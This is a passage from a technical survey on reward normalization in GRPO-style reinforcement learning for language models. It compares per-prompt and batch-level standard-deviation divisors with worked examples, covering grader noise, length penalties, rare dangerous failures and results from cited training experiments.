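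In the mathematics experiments, the rewards for correctness and for staying under a length limit were both binary, so a difference in range can't explain the results. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, but did slightly better with GRPO on two of the other four benchmarks.

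*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts GDPO for a different reason. If responses that gain on one criterion lose about as much on another, their totals barely differ, and dividing by that small spread magnifies noise. Standardizing each criterion separately prevents this. According to the paper, a small constant in the divisor handles any criterion that hardly varies, but this works only when the spread is about as small as the constant. For example, if seven of eight responses have the right format, the eighth still gets a format advantage of −2.65.

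Giving every criterion equal influence may also be the wrong goal. A short but wrong answer is of little use, yet any weighted sum rewards it for being short, whether the scale is narrow or broad. When Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the weight on length, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit about as often as before. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

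*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, reaches a similar conclusion. None of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline that counted other rewards only when the answer was correct. *What Broke & Why* attributes this to separate normalization diluting the correctness signal, but one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO.

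### When the model supplies its own options

In GRPO the options are the model's own responses, so one response with an unusual reward can change the scale for the rest. Suppose four of five responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows how the fifth response's reward affects the advantages of the others.

| Reward of the fifth response | Spread | Its advantage | Advantage at 0.6 | Advantage at 0.9 | Gap between 0.6 and 0.9 |
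|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 0.32 | −1.90 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −10 | 4.30 | −2.00 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

One very bad response shrinks the gap between the others by about two thirds, and a catastrophic one almost eliminates it. The catastrophic response gets an advantage of only −2.00, barely worse than the very bad response's −1.90, because no advantage in a group of five can exceed 2 in magnitude. Mean-centring alone would keep the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 at 0.3 in all three cases and give the catastrophic response −8.6.

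A prompt's weight relative to others therefore depends partly on chance. If each response has a 5% chance of scoring 0, about 23% of groups of five contain at least one such response, and the same improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 counts for much less in those groups than in the rest. As the model learns to avoid the bad response, such groups become rarer, and improving the remaining answers gains weight relative to improving answers to other prompts, even though nobody chose to give it more weight.

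### A broad scale for sequences of decisions

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had to choose a scale for agents that make many decisions in a row. Earlier work on variance voting hadn't specified which variance to equalize in that case. For each theory $k$, they estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the total future value, according to that theory, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's compromise policy. With $n$ actions and a mean of $\mu_k(s)$ in state $s$, they set

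$$\sigma_k^2=\mathbb E_s\!\left[\frac1n\sum_a\big(Q_k(s,a)-\mu_k(s)\big)^2\right]$$

and choose the action with the highest sum of $C_k\,\big(Q_k(s,a)-\mu_k(s)\big)/\sigma_k$, where $C_k$ is the credence in theory $k$. The mean is specific to one state, as it is specific to one prompt in GRPO, but the variance is an average over all the states the agent visits. They derive this rule by giving each theory a fixed budget of votes for a whole sequence of decisions and requiring the votes to be proportional to its preferences.

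Ecoffet and Lehman tested it in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under the utilitarian theory, diverting the trolley is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth $-X$. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. With two options, a narrow method would follow whichever theory had more credence, regardless of $X$. Their agent instead diverted the trolley more readily as $X$ grew.

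A simplified calculation shows why. If we treat the problem as a single choice, with $X$ spread evenly between 1 and 10, the utilitarian theory's scale is 2.60 and the deontological theory's is 0.5. Diverting the trolley then requires 37% credence in utilitarianism with ten people on the track and 84% with two.

Extreme options also cause problems for broad scales. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but diverted the trolley less often. In the simplified calculation, adding this action increases the utilitarian scale 54-fold and the deontological scale ninefold, so with ten people on the track, diverting the trolley requires 78% credence in utilitarianism instead of 37%.

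Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that counting only actions the current policy takes might help. GRPO already does something like this, since a response the model never produces can't affect the spread. But the scale then depends on the policy, which can create a different problem.

Their own method has this problem because it averages over the states the agent visits. In their example, two equally credible theories have average variances of 1252 and 1300 when the agent chooses one action. The theory with the smaller variance has slightly more influence and favours the other action. When the agent switches, the variances swap and it switches back, so it keeps alternating between the two actions. The variances did converge in their experiments, and they suggest that a policy that chose each action half the time would be stable in the example.

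Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a fixed prior partly to avoid this kind of difficulty. If the scale depends on a person's current beliefs about which options they will face, that person might have to choose A knowing they would afterwards wish they had chosen B. A developer with several criteria could do something similar by measuring each criterion's average spread on the starting model's responses and keeping those numbers for the whole run. The exchange rates between criteria would then stay the same across prompts and throughout training.

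### Scales for tasks and for agents

Some scales lie between narrow and broad. Lv and colleagues use a single divisor for each task, which is the same kind of average that Ecoffet and Lehman take over states. Dividing by it keeps differences in stakes within a task but largely removes them between tasks.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scale for each agent in a team of language models. In one of its systems, a verifier decides whether to look for more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The whole attempt earns one reward. Ordinary GRPO standardizes that reward over all attempts at the question and applies the result to every agent's steps. Dr. MAS instead computes the reward's mean and spread separately for each agent, using only the steps that agent took. Each scale still draws on attempts at only one question, so it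 covers even less than GRPO's does.

Feng and colleagues' argument concerns stability. If attempts have mean reward $m$ and spread $\sigma$, and the steps of agent $k$ have mean $m_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, that agent's average squared advantage under GRPO is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(m_k-m)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent takes one step in the failed attempt, one step in a successful attempt, and none in the rest. Its average squared advantage is about 3.6 under GRPO and 1 under Dr. MAS, so GRPO tends to give it larger and noisier updates.

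In one experiment, which used a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each role, the system trained with GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. Its average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 43.8% for Dr. MAS. In the other seven comparisons, Dr. MAS scored between 1 and 4.5 points higher than GRPO. Since Dr. MAS changes the mean as well as the divisor, these results don't show that a narrower divisor is better.

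### What would settle the choice

For a single reward, the choice between a narrow and a broad scale depends on whether a reward gap means the same thing on different prompts. A developer could test this by pairing improvements from different prompts and asking people which of the two matters more. If the raw reward gap predicts their answers better than the gap divided by the spread of rewards on that prompt, that supports a broad scale, and the reverse result supports a narrow one.

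For several criteria, the corresponding test is whether people would trade one criterion against another at the same rate on every prompt. A training experiment could also help by comparing GDPO with a version that uses the same weights but one fixed divisor per criterion. Liu, Dong and colleagues mainly compare GDPO with methods that add up the raw scores, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of choosing new scales on every prompt from the benefit of putting the criteria on comparable scales, which normalizing across all prompts would also provide.

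## Whether a small spread signals noise or low stakes

The responses to a prompt may all score almost alike for at least three reasons. They may really be about equally good, like three decent thank-you notes. The grader may make random errors larger than the differences between the responses, which leaves their order mostly to chance. Or the model may fail rarely but badly, for example by recommending a dangerous dose in one response out of sixteen.

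A developer would want to give little weight to differences between equally good responses, and there is nothing to learn from a random order, but a rare dangerous answer may deserve a lot of weight. The spread alone doesn't show which of these situations a prompt is in, and dividing by a small spread increases the weight in all of them.

### Signal and noise after standardization

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as a true value plus an error:

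$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

If the errors have variance $\tau^2$ and don't depend on the true values, the two variances add up, so the observed variance in a large group is about $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Standardization sets this total to 1 on every prompt. The share of it that reflects real differences between responses is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the grader's typical error is 0.05. The table compares a prompt whose true values have a spread of 0.5 with one whose true values have a spread of 0.01.

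| | True spread 0.5 | True spread 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed spread | 0.502 | 0.051 |
| Share of signal | 99% | 4% |
| Variance from noise, mean-centring only | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Variance from noise, standardized | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Dividing by the spread changes how much of each prompt's noise ends up in the update, but not the share of signal within either prompt. Signal makes up 98% of the total variance of the advantages across the two prompts with mean-centring only, and 51% after standardization.

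Random errors cancel on average, so they don't bias training, but they make the updates more erratic. They also reduce the prompt's weight, because dividing by the observed spread of 0.051 instead of the true spread of 0.01 multiplies a gain in true value by about 20 instead of 100. A consistent error does more harm because averaging doesn't remove it. If a grader always gives longer thank-you notes an extra 0.02, training favors longer notes, and dividing by a small spread strengthens that effect.

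*RAGEN-2* proves a lower limit on the noise. For a group of $G$ responses with observed spread $\sigma_r$, the expected squared error of the standardized gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac1G\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_r^2}\cdot\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\big].$$

In the table, the middle factor is 0.01 on the wide prompt and 0.96 on the narrow one. If the gradients have similar lengths, the limit is therefore about 97 times higher on the narrow prompt. The limit can't grow indefinitely as the spread shrinks, because the observed spread includes the noise, so the factor never exceeds 1.

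*RAGEN-2* also proves that, for advantages that are only mean-centred, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is at most $\sqrt G\,\sigma_r/\tau$, and concludes that noise dominates when the spread is small. The bound is too loose to support this conclusion because $\sigma_r$ is never smaller than $\tau$, so the bound never falls below $\sqrt G$, even if the rewards are pure noise. But the same proof gives a tighter bound if $\sigma_r$ is replaced with the spread of the true values. For groups of eight, the tighter bound is about 28 on the wide prompt and 0.57 on the narrow one, so noise does dominate there.

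### Removing the division for dense rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 user prompts, using dense scores from a reward model. They ran GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation for three rewards: quality alone, and quality multiplied by each of two measures of how much a response differs from the others in its group. Each cell in the table gives the result with the division, then without it. The first two columns are win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4o, and the last is the number of different answers the model gives to the same prompt.

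| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division helped in every comparison except one on Arena-Hard, where the 0.9-point loss is well within the margin of error. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with binary rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this contrast to the reward model's errors, which add noise to its rewards. They argue that a program that checks a final answer doesn't make such errors, so all the variance in its rewards is real.

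The results are good evidence against dividing this kind of dense reward by its spread, but they don't show that noise was the reason. Nobody measured $\tau$. Removing the division also reduces the weight on prompts whose responses really are about equally good, which could produce the same improvement. It also changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. And a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are fixed and the policy can learn them, unlike the fresh random errors in the formula.

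Binary rewards can also be noisy. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, and the model never solves a certain problem. About a third of groups of eight will contain at least one false pass. A lone false pass gets an advantage of 2.65 with standardization and 0.88 with mean-centring only. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that most methods handle reward noise before it reaches the update, and that the update itself should correct for it.

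### A length penalty that can't be turned down

Sometimes a developer knows why the spread is small because they chose it. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) wanted models to reach correct answers with less written reasoning. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 minus a penalty between 0 and $\alpha$ that grew with the response's length. Choosing a small $\alpha$ means deciding that brevity matters little compared with correctness.

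Now suppose every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer has the advantage

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3\approx1.73.$$

On prompts where rewards differ only by the length penalty, standardization cancels the penalty's size, so $\alpha=0.01$ pushes towards short answers as hard as $\alpha=0.4$. With a small penalty, a correct answer in a group where half the answers are wrong gets a standardized reward of only about +1, which is less than the shortest answer to an easy problem gets.

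When Arora and Zanette standardized the advantages, the responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their method leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With $\alpha=0.1$, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%.

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to zoom into very large photographs, proves a more extreme version. If all twelve answers in a group are correct and one receives an extra penalty, however small, that answer gets an advantage of −3.32, whereas a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets −1. The paper avoids the problem by using a single divisor for the whole batch.

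The pressure also grows as the model improves. At a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. These groups would produce no update without the length penalty, but when the penalty is combined with standardization, each produces a full-sized update based only on length.

A program counts tokens without error, so the reward differences in these groups contain no noise. Standardization does damage here only because it gives full weight to a difference that the developer had decided was minor.

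### When one vote counts like forty

In the recommendation study described earlier, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, standardization could make one person's vote count as much as forty votes. The amplification can be as large as the number of people who answered a request, but the median request had only two, so large amplification was rare.

The training results were similarly mixed. When the reward was the average over all the people who had answered, one run with standardization and no control on list length went badly wrong after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence from the starting model rising from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained well on the same kind of reward with a length control, and standardization slightly outperformed common scaling. With standardization, the model's lists of 20 recommendations included 22.5% of the titles people had suggested, compared with 22.0%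 with common scaling. Standardization can provably magnify a single vote fortyfold, which is a reason to check the data for such cases but isn't evidence that training will suffer.

The study also measured the noise in the earlier method's binary reward, which was 1 if a list matched the suggestions of one randomly chosen person and 0 otherwise. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages, leaving little that reflected the quality of the lists.

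### When a rare failure is grave

The strongest reason to want the division concerns a model that is nearly always safe. Suppose a checker gives 1 to fifteen safe responses and 0 to one dangerous one. The group's mean is 15/16, so mean-centring gives the dangerous response an advantage of −0.94. Standardization gives it

$$-\sqrt{\frac{15/16}{1/16}}=-\sqrt{15}\approx-3.87,$$

by the formula for incorrect responses, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives. Part of this fourfold increase only reflects larger updates in general, since the division doubles the advantages even in an evenly split group. A fairer comparison is with a failure in such a group. The lone dangerous response counts 1.9 times as much as that failure under mean-centring and 3.9 times as much under standardization.

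A developer of a medical assistant may well want this. A model that gives dangerous advice one time in sixteen still needs much more training, but mean-centring reduces the prompt's influence on training as the failures become rarer.

But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty for a rare low score whether or not the answer is dangerous. If fifteen thank-you notes score 0.55 and one scores 0.54, the clumsier note also gets −3.87. With mean-centring alone, it gets −0.009. A developer who knows that an answer is dangerous can instead keep mean-centring and set that answer's reward to −3.13 rather than 0. The dangerous answer then gets −3.87, while the clumsy note still gets −0.009.

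Dividing by the spread works against safety when failures are common. In the driving experiments of *Plan-R1* (2025), groups that included unsafe drives had a larger reward variance than groups with only safe drives, so GRPO gave the safety-critical cases less weight. The paper replaces the spread with a fixed constant, which keeps the updates large enough relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

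No rescaling of rewards helps with a failure that doesn't occur in the group. If 1% of responses are dangerous, 85% of groups of sixteen contain none.

### Errors from small groups

A group's mean and spread are only estimates, and they are poor ones when the group is small. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the mean for binary rewards, considering only groups with both correct and incorrect responses because other groups produce no update. In these groups, the mean is on average too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones.

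For example, if the true success rate is 0.1, groups of eight responses with mixed results have an average success rate of 0.176, because leaving out the 43% of groups where all eight responses failed raises the average of the rest. Responses in the mixed groups therefore look about 0.076 worse than they are, on average.

The paper's title suggests a more serious problem than the theorem supports. Yang and colleagues state that the error is zero across all groups, including the silent ones. This agrees with the earlier result that subtracting the group's mean doesn't favour any prompt. But the selection changes the balance between prompts if the code redraws responses to the same prompt until the results are mixed. With groups of eight, that would triple the weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 and hardly affect one at 0.5.

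Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the spread doesn't remove the error. At a success rate of 0.05, a correct response would have an advantage of 4.36 in a very large group, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65. This is a fault only if one wanted the large-group weights.

Their remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate across batches and uses it to give harder prompts more weight. They report that adding it to GRPO and several variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gains may come from the extra weight on hard prompts and not from correcting an error, because both would look the same in these results.

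With dense rewards, chance also affects the divisor. If rewards are normally distributed, the measured spread is typically off by about 25% in a group of eight and about 9% in a group of 64. Two prompts that should get the same weight will therefore often get noticeably different ones.

### A floor, a filter or a discount

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by very small numbers. The constant that most implementations add to the spread is too small to matter in the cases above. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which rewards agents for both success and efficiency, sets a much higher minimum for the divisor,

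$$\sigma_{\min}=\sqrt{p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})},$$

where $p_{\text{high}}$ is the success rate above which training starts to refine efficiency. If $p_{\text{high}}$ were 0.9, the minimum would be 0.3. In the length-penalty example, the shortest answer would then get an advantage of 0.17 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.67 for $\alpha=0.4$, so the developer's choice of penalty would matter again. The lone dangerous response would still get −3.1.

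Prompts whose spread is below the floor all have the same divisor, so their rewards are put on a common scale. Using a floor therefore means assuming that small differences in reward are comparable across prompts. A developer who standardizes because every prompt has its own unit can't consistently choose one floor for all of them.

In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) also bring back a fixed scale, though they describe it differently. They train models to follow up to six instructions at once, such as a word limit and a forbidden word, and the reward is the fraction they follow. They object that standardization treats a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8 the same as one with rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so they mix the standardized advantage with a second one, $2\sqrt C\,(r_i-0.5)$, where $C$ is the number of instructions. Subtracting a constant doesn't change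 the expected update, so on average this second part is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $2\sqrt C$. They then cap both parts and give negative values more weight than positive ones. Models trained with the full method followed all the instructions up to 5% more often than models trained with GRPO, but the method also samples responses differently, so the fixed scale may not explain the gain.

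*RAGEN-2* instead skips prompts with a small spread. It ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for, say, 90% of the batch's total variance. This assumes that a small spread means there is little to learn. One experiment supports the assumption for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *RAGEN-2* sorted the prompts by variance and trained separate models on each quarter. Models trained on the upper two quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and those trained on the lower two solved 10.7% and 11.0%.

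With GRPO, the filter raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. With Dr. GRPO, the filter made almost no difference on Sokoban. One would expect this if the filter mainly undoes the division, because prompts with a small spread have little influence without the division. In another FrozenLake run, where the filter lowered success by 5 points, all the prompts had similar variances, so it discarded prompts about as informative as those it kept. The filter also stopped helping when most of the agent's moves had random results, because noise widens the spread too.

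The filter is dangerous where rare failures matter. In a batch with seven evenly split groups and one group with a single dangerous response out of sixteen, the seven groups account for 97% of the total variance. The filter therefore drops the eighth group, and the dangerous response has no effect on training.

Discounting unreliable rewards is more precise, but the discount has to be applied outside the standardization. If a developer halves all the rewards in a group because the grader is unreliable there, standardization cancels the change. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) therefore keeps the group's average reliability as a separate factor in the update. If reliability is measured as the share of signal, the two prompts in the first table would have factors of 0.99 and 0.04, and the noisy prompt would contribute almost nothing to the update.

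This remedy requires an estimate of the noise. It also assumes that any difference the grader measures reliably deserves full weight, which can be wrong. The length penalty, for example, is measured exactly, so the factor is 1 and the shortest answer still gets 1.73.

### Grading the same responses again

Developers can measure the noise by having the grader score the same responses twice, without access to its earlier scores. If the errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of scores is $\operatorname{Var}(f)$, and half the average squared difference between them is $\tau^2$. Their correlation is then the share of signal, so it would be about 0.99 on the wide prompt and 0.04 on the narrow one. Eight responses are too few to estimate a correlation well, so developers would have to pool many prompts of the same kind.

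*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for how often a noisy judge gives an advantage the right sign. On the narrow prompt, with a group of eight, a response one true spread from the group's mean would get the right sign 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging 25 gradings of each response would raise this to 86%.

Better grading doesn't make standardization safe. Those 25 gradings would shrink the observed spread on the narrow prompt from 0.051 to 0.014, so GRPO would multiply a gain in true value by about 71 instead of 20. If the notes hardly differ in value, more accurate grading gives an unimportant prompt even more weight. The recommendation study fits this pattern. With common scaling, scoring each list against more people steadily improved the results, by a total of 1.4 percentage points. With standardization, the trend disappeared, although averaging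 over everyone still beat using a single person on the test set.

Repeated grading would show whether a small difference is real, but not whether it matters. A grader might deduct 0.02 for a wrong dose every time, and only someone who knows the stakes could tell that the deduction is far too small. Repetition also wouldn't reveal a grader's consistent errors, such as a bias toward long notes. A developer needs a different grader to find those errors, and more responses to find rare failures.

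## What training comparisons show

The arguments about noise, stakes and equal influence matter little in practice unless the choice of divisor changes the trained model. Several groups have tested this by training the same model on the same data with different divisors. In some tests the divisor made almost no difference, and in others the model trained with per-prompt division did clearly worse.

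### Close results

For *Magistral*, Mistral compared dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing them by one standard deviation per minibatch, and not dividing them. It found no significant effect on benchmark scores or on how quickly responses grew longer during training, and chose the minibatch version. The reward depended mostly on correctness. In the required format, a correct answer received 1 and a wrong one received 0.1, while length and language could each change the total by at most 0.1.

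Khatri and colleagues ran a longer comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 52,000 mathematics problems. The model gave 16 responses per problem, each scored 1 if correct and −1 if not. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate separately the ceiling that training approaches and the computing needed to approach it. After 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), all three rules performed similarly, though dividing by the batch's standard deviation did marginally better. The estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points across three runs of the same recipe, so a marginal lead could be chance.

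Khatri and colleagues then combined their best choices into one recipe and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of these runs reached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. They conclude that the divisor affects speed more than the ceiling.

### Tests that per-prompt division lost

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. To compare divisors, they subtracted the prompt's mean reward and divided by either the prompt's standard deviation or the batch's. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly higher accuracy. Training was unstable when they also used the batch's mean, while GRPO's normalization, which uses the prompt's mean and standard deviation, worked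 under every reward setting they tried. It therefore seems worth subtracting the prompt's mean, even if dividing by its standard deviation is not worthwhile.

Two tests used a hard limit on length. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer more briefly by giving 0 reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. When they divided rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept falling. When they used the standard deviation across the batch instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher for roughly the same number of tokens. AIME has only 30 questions, so 3% is about one question, although the evaluation averaged 16 answers to each.

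In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 if the group contained a correct answer shorter than that. The two runs differed only in the divisor. Rewards followed similar paths in both until about step 280, when they fell sharply in the run with per-prompt division. That run's accuracy on AMC, another set of competition problems, fell below 5% in mid-training, while the other run's stayed above 10%. Both figures are strangely low, since the smaller of the paper's two starting models scores 61.1% on AMC before this training. The test is better evidence about stability than about the quality of a finished model.

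The largest gap comes from *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), which tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which three or four numbers are combined with arithmetic to reach a target. A response earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct expression. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy when trained without dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, and 60% with that division. The share of puzzles it solved on all 32 attempts fell from 66% to 36%, while the share it solved at least once fell only from 94% to 86%. But a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the division, at 86% compared with 84%. The comparison has no error bars, and runs in this setting sometimes get stuck earning only the formatting reward, so part of the smaller model's gap may be chance.

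In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the division with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also gave partial credit for the steps before the first mistake in a wrong solution. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, first with the division and then without it.

| Starting model | Correctness only | Partial credit for correct openings |
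|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 → 34.0 | 34.8 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 → 37.0 | 35.9 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 → 43.3 | 42.6 → 44.0 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation improved results in every comparison. The gains were 0.3 to 0.4 points when the reward was for correctness alone and 0.6 to 2.1 points when it included partial credit. In a variant that never made a correct opening less likely, the gains were 0.8 to 2.4 points.

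The four models that Weng and colleagues trained without the division gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. Those figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't show whether leaving out the division helped.

Per-prompt standardization did better in other tests described earlier, however. It beat both alternatives in Ge and colleagues' GSM8K experiments and slightly outperformed common scaling in one of the recommendation runs.

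### Rewards with more than two levels

One possible explanation for the conflict is that dividing by the standard deviation does more harm when rewards can take many values, because it is then close to zero for some groups.

On Countdown, Park and colleagues used groups of four for most of the training. If the rewards had been only 0 or 1, every group with mixed results would have had nearly the same standard deviation, and dividing by it would have changed the balance between prompts by at most 15%. But responses also earned a reward of 0.1 for correct formatting. Early in training almost no expression is correct, so the rewards are almost all 0 or 0.1. If one response in four has the right format, the standard deviation is 0.05 (by the common formula that divides by $G-1$), and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 20.

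A well-formatted failure among three badly formatted ones then has an advantage of

$$\frac{0.1-0.025}{0.05}=1.5,$$

and a correct solution among three well-formatted failures has

$$\frac{1-0.325}{0.45}=1.5.$$

Without the division, the solution's advantage would be nine times as large. Park and colleagues also did one training run with only the positive advantages and another with only the negative ones. The negative-only run reproduced an early jump in response length. Enlarged negative advantages make every token of a failed response less likely, including the token that ends it, so the model keeps writing after it has answered.

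*Save the Good Prefix* seems to offer a cleaner test, because it varies the reward while keeping the models and data the same. But the partial credit interacts with the division in an unusual way. The method gives an advantage to each token, while it computes the spread from each response's average over its tokens. Suppose four wrong solutions have correct openings that take up 20%, 22%, 24% and 26% of their length, and each token in those openings is worth 0.5. The averages are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.115 and a spread of about 0.011. A token in a correct opening then has an advantage of

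$$\frac{0.5-0.115}{0.011}\approx 34,$$

far above the limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ that holds when each response has a single reward. Some of the extra benefit from removing the division therefore comes from this mismatch and wouldn't carry over to other dense rewards.

Finer rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the divisor mattered in *DLER* and *TRiMS*, which used rewards of 0 and 1, but not in *Magistral*, whose reward had several levels. Mistral's models may have followed the format so reliably that few groups contained responses differing only in format, which would have removed the problem seen in Countdown.

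### Filtering and step size

The comparisons that found a difference and those that found little don't divide by whether the code drops groups whose responses all earned the same reward. *Magistral* dropped such groups and found little difference, as did Khatri and colleagues' shorter test, which kept them. *TRiMS* also dropped them but found a difference, as did *DLER*'s comparison, which kept them.

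Filtering changes the size of the updates under common scaling. The centred rewards in a unanimous group are all zero, so they lower the batch's standard deviation, which is the divisor. If half the groups are unanimous, dropping them raises the divisor by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and shrinks the remaining advantages by about 30%. Changing the learning rate can compensate for this.

The losing rule may simply have had the wrong learning rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, per-prompt division at least doubles every update, and a rate that suits one rule may be too high for another. Khatri and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem than most. Its rewards were −1 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 1 in an evenly split group, so the division leaves that group's updates unchanged. The team also used AdamW, which largely cancels constant factors in the gradient. Neither they nor Mistral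 penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, so the division couldn't weaken such a penalty relative to the reward.

In *TRiMS*, the largest advantage was 3.75 with per-prompt division and 1.88 with the batch divisor. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response's centred reward is 15/16, so these advantages imply divisors of 0.25 and 0.5. In an evenly split group, correct responses get an advantage of 0.97 with per-prompt division and 1.00 with the batch divisor. The choice of divisor therefore made little difference in evenly split groups, but changed advantages by a factor of two in groups with one correct response. A wrong learning rate would have affected both kinds of group, so the balance between prompts is the more likely cause of the collapse.

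### Clipping and rare successes

Bian and colleagues argue that clipping is why that imbalance leads to failure. They take several training steps on each batch, so a response with a very large advantage soon reaches the clipping limit and contributes nothing to the remaining steps.

This may well explain the *TRiMS* result, but the division can do harm without clipping. Park and colleagues used batches and minibatches of the same size, which normally means one step per batch. At that step the old and new probabilities are equal, so nothing is clipped, yet Countdown had the largest gap. Clipping could still help explain the close results. *Magistral* and Khatri and colleagues both raised the upper clipping limit, which leaves more room for rare responses to become likely.

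At the start of *DLER*'s training, the model failed on all 16 attempts for nearly half the prompts, mostly because its responses were too long and were cut off. In many of the other groups, presumably only one or two responses finished within the length limit. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gives these groups twice the weight they would have if rewards were divided by the batch's standard deviation, and a lone success may only show that one response happened to be short.

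*DLER* offers a different explanation, that a tighter length limit increases the variance of the rewards and so biases the advantages. It reports that the average variance rises from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. But rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance much above 0.25, so these figures must measure something else. A larger spread would also make the updates smaller, because they are divided by it. Small spreads in groups with few successes, which *TRiMS* emphasizes, explain the damage better.

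*Magistral*'s data would have contained fewer such groups, because Mistral removed problems that its models never solved or solved too easily. This filtering helped cut the mathematics set from about 501,000 problems to 38,000. If the comparison of divisors used this set, most prompts started in the middle range, where the rules differ least.

Khatri and colleagues found more direct evidence about easy problems. They permanently dropped any problem once the model's success rate on it reached 90%, and this raised the model's performance ceiling. GRPO's objective gives extra weight to gains on such problems, but in this experiment giving them no weight worked better. Part of the benefit probably came from using the saved compute on harder problems.

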